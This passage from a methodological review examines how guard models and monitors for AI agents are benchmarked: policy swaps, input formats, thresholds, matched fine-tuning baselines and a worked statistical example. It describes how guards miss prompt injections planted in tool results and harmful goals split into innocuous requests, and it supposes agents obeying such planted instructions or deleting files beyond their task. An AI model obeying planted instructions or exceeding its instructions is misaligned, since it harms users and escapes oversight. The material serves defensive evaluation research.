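Even PIGuard's recall is hard to interpret because the harmless items are chatbot prompts, while all the attacks are inside emails or tables. A detector that flagged every email and table, with or without an attack, would get a perfect score. ProtectAI v2's results show that the form of the text can matter more than the attack: it flagged about 25% of the harmless prompts but only 4% of the attacks in tables. Mozilla.ai could have tested for this effect of format by adding emails and tables with no injected instructions.

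## Experiments that change one part of the comparison

A few studies keep the guard and the test items the same, or nearly the same, and change only the policy text, the input format or the training.

### Replacing the policy text

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4 twice on the same records of AI agents at work, once with the guard's own hazard categories and once with a policy list for the benchmark in their place. It also tested Qwen3Guard 8B, whose prompt has no place for a custom policy.

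The records cover two kinds of attack. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into small requests that each look harmless. In others, the user's request is harmless, but a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it.

Pramod and colleagues ran each guard after every message from the agent and scored the whole run by its highest-scoring message. An early harmful step could therefore count even though the guard's verdict applies only to the last message it receives. Recall in the table is for thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs:

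| Guard and policy | AUC, split-up requests | AUC, injection | Recall, split-up requests | Recall, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.913 | 0.803 | 83.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's policy | 0.928 | 0.802 | 89.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, own categories | 0.897 | 0.634 | 69.3% | 24.2% |

Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's policy instead of Meta's categories helped a little with split-up requests. AUC rose by only 0.015, but the share of harmful runs that the guard missed fell from 16.6% to 10.5%. On injections, AUC didn't improve, but recall rose by three points. The guard was worse at detecting injections than split-up requests under both policies, and the AUC gap was slightly larger with the benchmark's policy (0.126) than with Meta's categories (0.110).

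The design of the harmless runs helps explain why a different list of harms made so little difference. Every run in the injection test contains a planted instruction. In the harmless runs, the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A guard that reacts to hostile text will react to both kinds of run. To tell them apart, it has to detect that the agent did something the user never asked for. That action may be ordinary, such as sending a payment, which would be harmless if the user had requested it.

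Pramod and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy accounts for none of the injection gap. They also explain that the guards compare a transcript with categories of content, none of which describes an agent acting on an instruction its user never gave. If this is also true of the replacement list, neither list gave the guard a category for the failure it was supposed to detect. The experiment shows that this list didn't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out that another policy text could.

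Better wording alone would probably not be enough for Llama Guard 4 to recognise injections. Meta trained it to match messages to content harms, but recognising an injection also requires keeping track of who gave each instruction. A guard may also fail to apply a new rule, even a well-written one.

### Whether guards follow a changed policy

Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*, 2026) deleted rules from a supplied policy to test how closely models follow it. They used Qwen3-4B, with and without written reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model from *DynaGuard* (2025), which describes models trained to apply rules that a developer writes.

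When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, the models mostly answered "safe" and their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, so the policy text clearly affected their verdicts. In a second test, the researchers deleted only the rules that an unsafe item violated, which changed the correct verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with written reasoning. DynaGuard switched in only 36%, although it was the only one of the three models built for this task.

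DynaGuard often seems to flag content that looks harmful whether or not a rule forbids it. Some of its "unsafe" verdicts may be defensible, because a remaining rule can overlap with the deleted one. But all three models were tested on the same items, so overlap doesn't easily explain why DynaGuard did so much worse than the general models.

Li and colleagues go further and conclude that training DynaGuard on policies weakened its ability to reason about them. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because DynaGuard is a fine-tuned Qwen3 model, presumably the one with eight billion parameters, and the general models in the test have four billion. Running the same test on DynaGuard's own base model would show whether the training weakened that ability.

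The order of the rules also mattered, though it should have no effect on the correct answer. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on GuardSet-X, a benchmark of policy violations, with the rules in their original order and then in other orders:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% |
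| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% |

DynaGuard leads Qwen3-4B with reasoning by more than four points with the original order, but trails it by more than three after reordering. Testing only one order could make either model look like the better baseline, depending on the order chosen. GuardReasoner gained six points from reordering, so the original order doesn't favour every model.

Image guards have similar trouble with changed policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests them on images whose correct label depends on the policy, and finds that existing models often recognise risky content without reliably following the changed rules. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that the developers of LlavaGuard, an image guard advertised as configurable, trained and evaluated it on a single policy. A policy field in a guard's prompt is therefore weak evidence that the guard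 will apply the policy a researcher supplies.

*SingGuard* (2026) offers a plausible reason. A guard trained under one policy can learn to match surface features of the content to a fixed label, largely ignoring the rules. SingGuard's developers tried to prevent this by training on the same content under different policies and relabeling it for each one. For instance, an unsafe item might become safe when they added an exemption. Similar training might make Llama Guard 4 respond more strongly to a new policy.

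Guards also receive policies in different ways, as *SafePyramid* (2026) notes when it introduces a benchmark for guards that take a policy at run time. Giving every guard the same policy text may therefore not give them equivalent instructions.

#### Rewording the question for a general model

The wording of a prompt can change a result even when the model and the test items stay the same. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to look for injections hidden in outside text such as emails. The model's recall ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the prompt.

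The false-positive rate rose too, from 1.4% for the version with 11% recall to 18.9% for the version with 93%. The high-recall version, which gave the model the role of a security analyst, flagged 91% of harmless emails in one dataset. Much of the difference in recall probably comes from a shift in the operating point. The best version that Fomin considered usable caught 46% of injections with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

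### Giving each message its own turn

The chat templates of Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are designed for alternating user and assistant turns, but agent records also contain tool results. Llama Guard 4 returns an error if it receives tool results unmodified, and Qwen3Guard drops them without an error. Pramod and colleagues labeled the tool results, put them in user turns, and merged consecutive messages from the same role.

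To check whether merging the messages had hurt the guards, they rescored a sample of the runs with each message in its own turn, separated by neutral filler. AUC on injections fell by 0.012 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.019 for Qwen3Guard. On split-up requests, it didn't change for Llama Guard 4 and rose by 0.014 for Qwen3Guard. These effects are too small for merging to explain the drop in AUC from split-up requests to injections, which was 0.11 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.26 for Qwen3Guard.

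However, separating the messages doesn't give the guard a proper place for tool results. The templates still have only two roles, so an instruction planted in a tool result presumably still arrived in a user turn. That could make it look like the user's own instruction, and the guard needs to distinguish the two. Pramod and colleagues labeled the tool results but didn't test whether the guards used the label.

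They also use the result to dispute a claim from TraceSafe, the tool-use benchmark where scores correlated strongly with skill at handling structured data. Since separating the messages barely changed AUC, they argue that the guards are limited by what they look for, not by what they can parse. They may well be right, but a guard that can't interpret a tool call will still struggle when the call has its own turn. Simplifying the tool calls or translating them into plain English would test their argument more directly.

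### Changing the harmless runs

Pramod and colleagues also changed the harmless runs in the test. They copied harmful runs up to just before the agent's first harmful action, then ended the copies with the agent refusing. They kept each guard at the threshold that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs.

The guards flagged 30% to 36% of these new runs. All the flags were on messages before the refusal. It is debatable whether these are false alarms, because the user was still working towards a harmful goal. But under the benchmark's definition, which depends on what the agent does, the false-positive rate at least tripled with no change to the guard or its threshold. A false-positive rate measured on easy harmless items may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on difficult ones.

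### Fine-tuning the guard on the target data

In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used matched fine-tuning to compare Llama Guard 3 8B with a new guard, also called ThinkGuard. They fine-tuned the new guard from Llama Guard 3 to give a verdict and then a critique explaining it. Larger models, including GPT-4o, wrote the critiques for the training data.

They compared ThinkGuard with Llama Guard 3 off the shelf, with a few worked examples in its prompt, and after fine-tuning on safety labels without critiques. The training data came from BeaverTails, so the other three test sets were new to both fine-tuned versions. The F1 scores were:

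| Version of Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 64.5 | 43.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 |
| Examples in the prompt | 56.5 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 73.6 |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 83.7 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| ThinkGuard | 82.3 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 |

On BeaverTails, ThinkGuard scores almost 18 points higher than the off-the-shelf guard but slightly lower than the version trained on labels alone. The critiques therefore contributed nothing to its lead on this measure. The abstract reports a 27-point gain in macro F1 on BeaverTails, averaged here over harm categories, and fine-tuning on labels alone produced 26 of those points.

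The critiques seem to have helped more on unfamiliar data. Averaged over the other three sets, the off-the-shelf guard scores 64.4, the version trained on labels 68.5, and ThinkGuard 72.5. Training on labels and adding critiques each contribute about four points, so comparing ThinkGuard only with the off-the-shelf guard would make the gain from critiques look about twice as large as it is. Wen and colleagues still have reasonable evidence that their method generalises better.

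#### What the training changed

Llama Guard 3's F1 on BeaverTails rose by 19 points after fine-tuning on labels, but its AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose only from 87.9 to 91.0, so the off-the-shelf guard already ranked the items well. Fine-tuning may have mainly moved its operating point and taught it the names of the BeaverTails categories.

The names matter because, for most of the guards, Wen and colleagues counted an "unsafe" verdict as correct only if the guard also gave the right harm category. WildGuard doesn't output categories, so only its verdict had to be right. Its F1 of 78.9 on BeaverTails is therefore not comparable with Llama Guard 3's 64.5, and some of that gap may come from the scoring rule.

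Examples in the prompt were a poor substitute for training. They lowered Llama Guard 3's F1 on BeaverTails by eight points and its AUPRC by 12, and barely changed its F1 on the other sets. Category descriptions and a few examples had helped the first Llama Guard on OpenAI's data, so the effect may depend on the guard and the examples. Wen and colleagues also found that the version with examples sometimes repeated "unsafe" instead of naming a category, which their scoring rule would count as an error.

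ThinkGuard's small advantage over the version trained on labels also depended on the order of its output. Its macro F1 on BeaverTails was 76.4 when it wrote the verdict first and 69.3 when it wrote the explanation first. The version trained on labels scored 75.4. Wen and colleagues appear to have chosen the order using the same test set, which would slightly favor ThinkGuard because the baseline involved no comparable choice.

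### Testing on sources absent from training

Training on the target data also raises the question of how much of a new method's score would hold up on data from other sources. Fomin collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 items in total, and trained linear probes on a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of these numbers as its score.

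In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test items are different but come from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with leaving out a whole dataset, training on the others and testing on the one left out. This was repeated for each dataset, after merging two very similar ones. The AUCs for four language models were:

| Model supplying the activations | Same datasets | Dataset left out |
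|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four look almost perfect on familiar datasets, and the ordinary test gives little indication that two of them will do much worse on new ones. A separate test set taken from the same datasets didn't expose the problem either, with the Llama classifier reaching an AUC of 0.997.

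The most likely cause of the drops in accuracy is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly. Fomin trained another classifier to name each prompt's dataset, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also dropped sharply on datasets with both kinds of prompt. On one that is half malicious, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that dataset was left out of training.

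Some of the drop in AUC may have other causes. Leaving out a dataset can remove most of the examples of one kind of attack, so the test sometimes involves a new attack as well as a new source. Fomin also pooled scores from separately trained classifiers whose best thresholds varied widely. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even when both rank their own items well.

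Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources did little to fix the problem, changing overall performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. These results are for probes. Fine-tuned guards may have larger or smaller gaps, though the DeBERTa and Gemma models in the GuardChain study also did much worse on new collections.

#### What this implies for a new method's lead

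Suppose a new method and an off-the-shelf guard both have an AUC of 0.912 on unfamiliar data. If the new method behaves like Fomin's Llama classifier, it will score 0.996 on the datasets it was trained on. If the guard wasn't trained on those datasets, the new method will appear to lead by more than eight points, although it is no better on unfamiliar data.

Fomin's own comparison with existing guards avoids most of this advantage, because the probe's scores come from datasets absent from its training. The table shows the share of each type of attack that each detector caught, with the probe at the stricter of two fixed thresholds:

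| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Injections in outside text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard and the probe have similar false-positive rates, so we can roughly compare their recall. Llama Guard is far better at detecting plain harmful requests, which Meta built it to detect, and the probe is better at everything else. Prompt Guard 2 is harder to compare because its false-positive rate is very low. With a lower threshold, it would catch more attacks and might match the probe on jailbreaks.

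*PolicyMem* (2026) tests a different kind of change and reports a more encouraging result. Its detector, which compares text with a stored memory of policies, was trained on four taxonomies and tested on a fifth whose policies had been removed from memory. Performance remained strong when each of the five taxonomies was left out in turn.

These findings are compatible. Taxonomies overlap a lot (most cover violence in some form, for example), so a detector can recognize most of the harms in a taxonomy it wasn't trained on. The *PolicyMem* test also used a score that doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector could do well on the test and still need a new threshold for use under the new policy.

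### Mismatches that nobody has isolated

Preparation is the mismatch between guard and task with the clearest evidence. Wen and colleagues changed the training but kept the same starting model, and the effect was large. The results for untrained base models in *AgentDoG* suggest that preparation also matters for agent trajectories, but none of these studies fine-tuned Llama Guard on trajectories. It might learn the task as quickly as a general model, or its earlier training on chat might interfere.

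Merging messages is the only input-format choice that has been tested on its own, and it changed AUC by at most about 0.02. The 46-point gap between two papers' scores for Llama Guard 3 on R-Judge suggests that other choices may matter far more. Nobody has changed only the instruction to judge the last message, or only the role given to tool results, while keeping the trajectories the same.

The evidence on coverage is also incomplete. A direct test of the coverage formula would be to give Llama Guard 4's prompt a category for obeying planted instructions and rescore the same injection runs. The policy swap was similar but apparently left out this category.

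Default thresholds and class balance don't need an experiment of this kind, because AUC and simple arithmetic already show their effects.

The effects may also depend on each other. A new policy might do nothing for an off-the-shelf guard but help a lot once the guard has been trained on varied policies. Changing one factor at a time would miss this. Testing the guard with the old and new policies, both before and after that training, would detect it with only four runs on the same items.

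## What a fair baseline requires

Weak baselines are an old problem in machine learning. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained many methods for judging whether two images are similar, using the same network and tuning procedure for each. Most of the reported progress disappeared. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), 60 of those papers had understated how well the standard methods perform.

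The problem persists. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on machine learning for networks. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly lower score than another paper had already published for it. Many of the gaps were large. In 38.5% of cases, the better published score would have closed at least half the distance between the method and the best result on record. Some of the differences may come from mismatched test procedures, and one low score in a large table doesn't discredit a paper.

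A repurposed guard can suffer from poor tuning too, and also from the wrong template, policy or threshold. These steps deal with each problem in turn:

1. State whether the comparison answers the deployment question or the method question.
2. List which of the test set's harm categories the guard covers.
3. Use the guard's native interface, and supply the new policy if the guard accepts one.
4. Decide how to convert every possible output into a test label before running the test.
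5. Reproduce a published score on the guard's native task.
6. Add a prompted general model, the new method's untrained base model and a baseline with matched fine-tuning.
7. Tune every threshold on the same validation data.
8. Compare recall at equal false-positive rates.
9. Report covered and uncovered categories separately, with paired tests and confidence intervals.

### The question and the guard's coverage

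The question comes first because it determines which baselines a paper needs. The deployment question requires the guard as released, with its default threshold, while the method question requires a baseline trained on the same data as the new method. Majhi and colleagues reported these separately, with models trained on the paper's data in the main comparison and off-the-shelf guards in an appendix.

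*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognise sound research proposals, also distinguishes baselines by the question they answer. Its simple baselines include always answering "high" and always answering "low". It leaves out a trained text classifier on the grounds that this would instead test how much a model can learn from the labelled examples.

If a new guard is meant for several kinds of deployment, it needs a suitable rival for each. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, trained a guard with 0.6 billion parameters to handle chats, agent trajectories and written policies. They compared it with chat guards, a trajectory guard and two guards that apply policies. These are some of the F1 scores:

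| Guard | Built for | ATBench (trajectories) | PolicyGuardBench (policies) | DynaBench (policies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Chats | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Trajectories | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard 4B | Policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | All of these | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

A specialised guard beats UniGuard on every benchmark, though only narrowly on DynaBench. If Pham and colleagues had compared UniGuard only with chat guards, it would have led by more than 50 points on ATBench. With the specialised guards included, the results support the more modest and more useful claim that one small model does fairly well on all three benchmarks.

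Researchers should decide which categories the guard covers before anyone sees the results, because borderline cases are easy to assign in whichever way suits the new method. Two people can independently compare the test categories with the guard's taxonomy and mark each one as covered, not covered or unclear. They should also check whether the guard was trained on any of the test data. Hu reported results with this overlap separately for WildGuard and Aegis.

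### Interface, policy and outputs

Jiang and colleagues document their set-up for RePolicy in unusual detail. For each of the nine guards, they give the exact version, the input format for trajectories, the length limits and the output that counted as "unsafe". For ShieldGemma, for instance, they supplied the whole transcript, put a guideline about agent behaviour in the policy slot, and counted a trajectory as unsafe if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.5. If a guard needed a user request and the record had none, they inserted a fixed neutral sentence.

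Where a guard accepted a written criterion, they also instructed it to judge only what the agent did, so a harmful request that the agent refused would count as safe. Another team can rerun this set-up or object to a particular choice, which is much harder when researchers report only that they used official templates.

The comparison was less even for the general models than for DynaGuard. Jiang and colleagues gave DynaGuard the policies that RePolicy chooses from, but gave the general models only the trajectory and a short instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average F1 of 84.2 without the policies, four points below RePolicy's 88.2 with them. In SafePro, written policies helped some general models much more than others, so it's hard to say how they would have affected Claude Sonnet's score, but they could plausibly have closed the four-point gap.

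Giving a guard the policy usually takes one extra run. The policy may not help much, as Pramod and colleagues found with Llama Guard 4, but without that run nobody can tell whether the guard failed because it had the wrong instructions.

Yan and colleagues put a description of the behaviour they wanted OwlSight to detect in gpt-oss-safeguard's system prompt, in ShieldGemma's guideline and in a custom category, "O1", for Llama Guard 4. Qwen3Guard had no place for a custom description, so they used its ordinary "unsafe" verdict as a proxy and said so. This is reasonable, but the proxy's average of 11.3 still appears beside gpt-oss-safeguard's 48.8, even though Qwen3Guard was not given the description. A separate average for the categories that Qwen3Guard covers would be easier to interpret.

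Yan and colleagues decided how to convert the guards' outputs to labels before testing, so the results couldn't influence the conversion. They also saved the raw outputs, which can be scored under another conversion without rerunning the guards. This is useful for outputs such as "controversial", which can reasonably count as either safe or unsafe, because a paper can report results for both.

### Reproducing a published score

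A guard may score badly because of a bug in the researcher's code. A quick way to check is to run the same code on a benchmark reported in the guard's documentation. If the result is well below the published score, something is wrong with the template, the model version or the way the code reads the output.

The ATBench results show why this matters. Three teams tested overlapping sets of models on it, with these F1 scores:

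| Model | Li and colleagues | Pham and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 71.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | – | 8.3 | 58.3 |
| DynaGuard 4B | – | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 41.7 | – | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | – | 96.8 |

The first two teams report the same score for AgentDoG, which was built to judge trajectories. Jiang and colleagues report a score almost 17 points higher. Label corrections can't explain that gap, because they changed only five of the benchmark's 1,000 labels. Li and colleagues, who built ATBench, changed four labels from "unsafe" to "safe" and one the other way in a final check. Jiang and colleagues' copy may predate those corrections, since it has 500 unsafe trajectories and the released version has 497.

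GPT-5.4's score is also 20 points higher, so the cause probably isn't specific to guards. The teams may have given the models different text or different versions of the trajectories. The higher scores don't disadvantage the baselines within RePolicy's own comparison, but they mean that RePolicy's ATBench score of 99.4 can't fairly be compared with scores from the other papers.

Reproducing a guard's published score on chat prompts can confirm that the guard is working, but not that the researcher has converted trajectories into its chat template sensibly. Usually no published score exists for that conversion, so the researcher has to try more than one format on validation data.

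A public record of scores would make this step easier. Ritzert found fewer understated baselines on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a maintained leaderboard, although its standardised tests may also have helped. A record for guards would need to list the template, the way outputs were converted and the threshold used for each score.

### Three more baselines

A prompted general model shows whether the task needs a specialised detector. It should receive the same definition of "unsafe" as the new method. The new method's base model, tested before the method's training, shows how much that training added in total. A baseline with matched fine-tuning shows how much of that gain an ordinary method would have produced from the same data.

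UniGuard's results include the last two of these for its own starting point, Qwen3Guard 0.6B. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote them as chats and agent records, which gave about 8,500 training texts. Besides ordinary training on labels, they used two additional objectives. One encourages the model to represent the same case similarly in every format, and the other penalises confidence that doesn't match its reliability. The F1 scores were:

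| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, off the shelf | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the additional objectives | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced 32 of the 45 points that UniGuard gained on average, and the additional objectives produced the other 13. That 13-point gain is still large, and it is much better evidence for the method than the 45-point total.

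On ATBench, a detector that flagged all 1,000 trajectories would have an F1 of 66.40, which matches UniGuard's score to two decimal places. This could be a coincidence, but the results table gives neither recall nor the false-positive rate, so readers can't rule out that the additional objectives mostly taught the model to flag more trajectories. Adding a row for a detector that flags everything would have taken no effort and would have alerted readers to this possibility.

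Matched fine-tuning also requires a comparable tuning budget for each method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control and recommends stating the tuning budget, for instance 30 validation runs for every algorithm. If a team tries 30 settings for its own method and one for the fine-tuned guard, part of the difference in performance comes from the extra search.

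### Thresholds and false-positive rates

Every system that produces a score should have its threshold set on the same validation data, and those data should resemble the test set. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold on their development data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases and pass the rest to a reviewer. On the three new benchmarks, full UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases, and the version without the confidence objective decided 34% to 42%. A threshold chosen on chat prompts may be just as unreliable on trajectories.

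Setting each system's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, such as 5%, ensures that a difference in recall doesn't come from one system flagging more of everything. The rate should be one that a product could tolerate. Reporting the released guard's results at its default threshold is also useful, because developers who install it without tuning will use that threshold.

Some commercial models return a label without a probability, so researchers can't set a threshold for them. They can instead measure the commercial model's false-positive rate and set the new method's threshold to give the same rate.

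### A worked example

In this invented example, a team has built a detector for agents that exceed their instructions, such as by deleting files that the user only asked them to list. The test set has 500 trajectories, of which 200 are unsafe. The team also has 4,000 trajectories for training and 400 for validation, of which 300 are safe. All three sets come from the same kinds of agents, but no scenario appears in more than one set.

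The team needs to answer both the method question (whether its training method is better than ordinary fine-tuning) and the deployment question (whether developers could just use an existing chat guard). Two team members find that the guard's taxonomy covers 40% of the unsafe trajectories (80 of 200), mostly privacy leaks and fraud.

The guard judges only the last message, so the team runs it after every message from the agent and keeps the highest score. The team decides in advance, in writing, to count an unreadable reply from the guard as "not flagged". It then runs the guard on a benchmark of chat prompts and gets an F1 of 0.71, while the guard's developers report 0.85. The team finds that its code put user messages in the agent's slot. After fixing this, it gets 0.84, which is close enough to the reported score.

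The team fine-tunes the guard and its own base model on the 4,000 training trajectories, using labels alone. It tries 12 settings for each, the same number as for the new method. For every system in the table, it chooses the threshold that flags 15 of the 300 safe validation trajectories, or 5%. The number of unsafe test trajectories that each one catches is:

| System | Covered harms (of 80) | Other harms (of 120) | All (of 200) |
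|---|---|---|---|
| Guard as released | 56 | 12 | 68 (34%) |
| Guard with the new policy | 58 | 26 | 84 (42%) |
| Base model, untrained | 40 | 36 | 76 (38%) |
| Base model, fine-tuned on labels | 66 | 82 | 148 (74%) |
| Guard, fine-tuned on labels | 68 | 84 | 152 (76%) |
| New method | 70 | 92 | 162 (81%) |

The new method leads the released guard by 47 points. Supplying the policy closes 8 of them and fine-tuning the guard closes another 34, leaving 5. The first two columns show that the released guard trails the new method by 17.5 points on the harms the guard covers and by 67 points on the others.

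The team also runs the released guard at its default threshold to see how it would perform if a developer installed it without tuning. It catches only 24% of the unsafe trajectories and flags 2% of the safe ones.

The prompted general model returns only labels. It catches 140 unsafe trajectories (70%) and flags 24 of the 300 safe ones (8%). When the team lowers the new method's threshold so that it also flags 8% of the safe trajectories, it catches 170 unsafe ones (85%). Comparing the general model's 70% with the new method's 81% in the table would have understated the new method's lead.

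#### Is the five-point lead real?

The new method and the fine-tuned guard saw the same 200 unsafe trajectories, so the team can examine the cases where the two disagree. The new method caught 24 that the guard missed, and the guard caught 14 that the new method missed. McNemar's exact test treats each disagreement as a coin toss, as it would be if the two were equally good. In that case, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time.

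Let $b$ and $c$ be the two kinds of disagreement and $n$ the number of unsafe trajectories. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in recall is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

With $b = 24$, $c = 14$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from −1 to 11 points. Treating the results as coming from separate test sets would give a wider interval, from −3 to 13 points. Pairing narrows the interval because many trajectories are easy or hard for both systems, and these provide little evidence of which is better.

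So the team can't yet claim that its method beats ordinary fine-tuning of the guard. If the true lead is five points and the two systems continue to disagree on the same share of trajectories, the team would need roughly 600 unsafe trajectories for an 80% chance of a significant result. The data do support a lead over the released guard. The new method caught 98 trajectories that the released guard missed, and missed only 4 that the released guard caught, which gives an interval of about 40 to 54 points for the lead.

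These intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from setting thresholds on validation data. A threshold that flags 5% of the safe validation trajectories won't flag exactly 5% of the safe test trajectories. Even if it flags 15 of the 300 in the test set, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 3% to 8%. The team should therefore report each system's false-positive rate on the test set. If the new method flagged 7% and the guard 4%, some of the five-point lead would come from the new method's looser threshold.

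Fine-tuning is also partly random, so the team should train each system several times. If several test trajectories come from the same scenario, they aren't independent, so the team should compute confidence intervals by resampling scenarios rather than individual trajectories.

#### Testing across several benchmarks

Many papers average over a handful of benchmarks, and a statistical test that counts each benchmark as one observation then has very little power to detect a difference. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more computing time improves the baselines that an AI agent builds. The average score on nine tasks rose from 0.88 to 0.96, but a paired Wilcoxon test, corrected for four comparisons, gave a p-value of 0.16.

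With six benchmarks, as in RePolicy's evaluation, the two-sided version of this test can't give a p-value below 0.031, even if the new guard wins on all six. After correction for comparisons with 19 other systems, no result could be significant. Paired tests on the items within each benchmark use far more data.

### Cost, and models that nobody ships

Matched fine-tuning adds an expense, but a group will have paid a similar amount to develop its own method. Yan and colleagues trained their four-billion-parameter monitor for 9.8 hours on two H200 graphics processors, or about 20 processor-hours. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, a similar run for a guard of the same size would cost about $80, and 12 settings would cost a little under $1,000, which isn't trivial for a small academic group. A 12-billion-parameter guard would cost more.

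A team that lacks the resources to repeat its whole training process for a guard can still get a useful baseline by repeating only the supervised part. In RePolicy, supervised training on 5,000 examples raised the average F1 from 58.5 to 87.0, while reinforcement learning on 14,425 examples, with 16 attempts at each, added only 1.2 points. The team can also fine-tune its own base model on labels alone, which needs almost no new code.

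The researcher's time may be the larger constraint, but AI agents are reducing how much is needed. Ellington and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers, with 30 minutes of running time per attempt and no pretrained weights or graphics processor. The typical baseline recovered 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published deep learning model, and on 12 tasks it matched or beat the published model. The agent could see the published score for most tasks, and none of the tasks involved fine-tuning a guard. Still, lack of time is becoming a weaker excuse for not building a better baseline.

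A guard model fine-tuned on the same data as the new method separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Some object that developers have no use for the score of a model nobody ships, but this comparison doesn't depend on anyone deploying the guard.

Some developers might still want to install a fine-tuned guard. UniGuard is one, and its F1 on eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses averaged only 0.35 points below the original guard's, with a largest drop of about one point. But after fine-tuning, AgentDoG was worse than its base model at judging single actions, so anyone who plans to ship a fine-tuned guard should first rerun the benchmarks for its original task.

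A fine-tuned score alone would mislead developers, who might download the guard and expect the same performance. Reporting both versions in adjacent rows avoids this. The released guard's score shows how well it works as downloaded, and the fine-tuned guard's score shows how the new method compares with a classifier trained for the same task. If outsiders can't fine-tune a closed moderation service, authors can use a fine-tuned open guard in the second row and limit their claims about the closed service to how well it works as sold.

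## What a reported score can and cannot support

Many papers report only an off-the-shelf score for a guard, so readers have to decide what they can conclude from that score alone. Some researchers decline to compare guards that have different taxonomies. Others compare them with a caveat, and at least one argues that a guard's original purpose is irrelevant.

### Declining to compare

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, train small classifiers to copy the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 8B. The classifiers sort prompts into seven categories of harm and are cheap enough to run without a graphics processor. The paper compares them with Llama Guard 3 but not with ShieldGemma or Granite Guardian, whose categories don't map cleanly onto the seven. The researchers argue that if they forced a mapping,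 any disagreements would "reflect the mapping rather than the models".

If a guard has one broad category for dangerous content, nobody can tell whether it flagged a prompt for weapons or for self-harm. This is a good reason to leave such guards out of the main results, which score each category separately.

But the paper also reports results that ignore the categories and count any flag as a block. On 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 catches 73.6% of the harmful ones and flags 4.8% of the harmless ones. The smallest generative classifier catches 70.8% and flags 3.8%. ShieldGemma could have been included in this comparison without mapping. Its narrow policy would still lower its recall, but separate results for the harms it covers would show by how much.

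The paper still relies on mappings, even though it leaves out the other guards. Its correct labels come from converting each benchmark's own categories into the seven, and 441 of the 6,802 test items fit none of the seven. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well the converted labels match human judgement.

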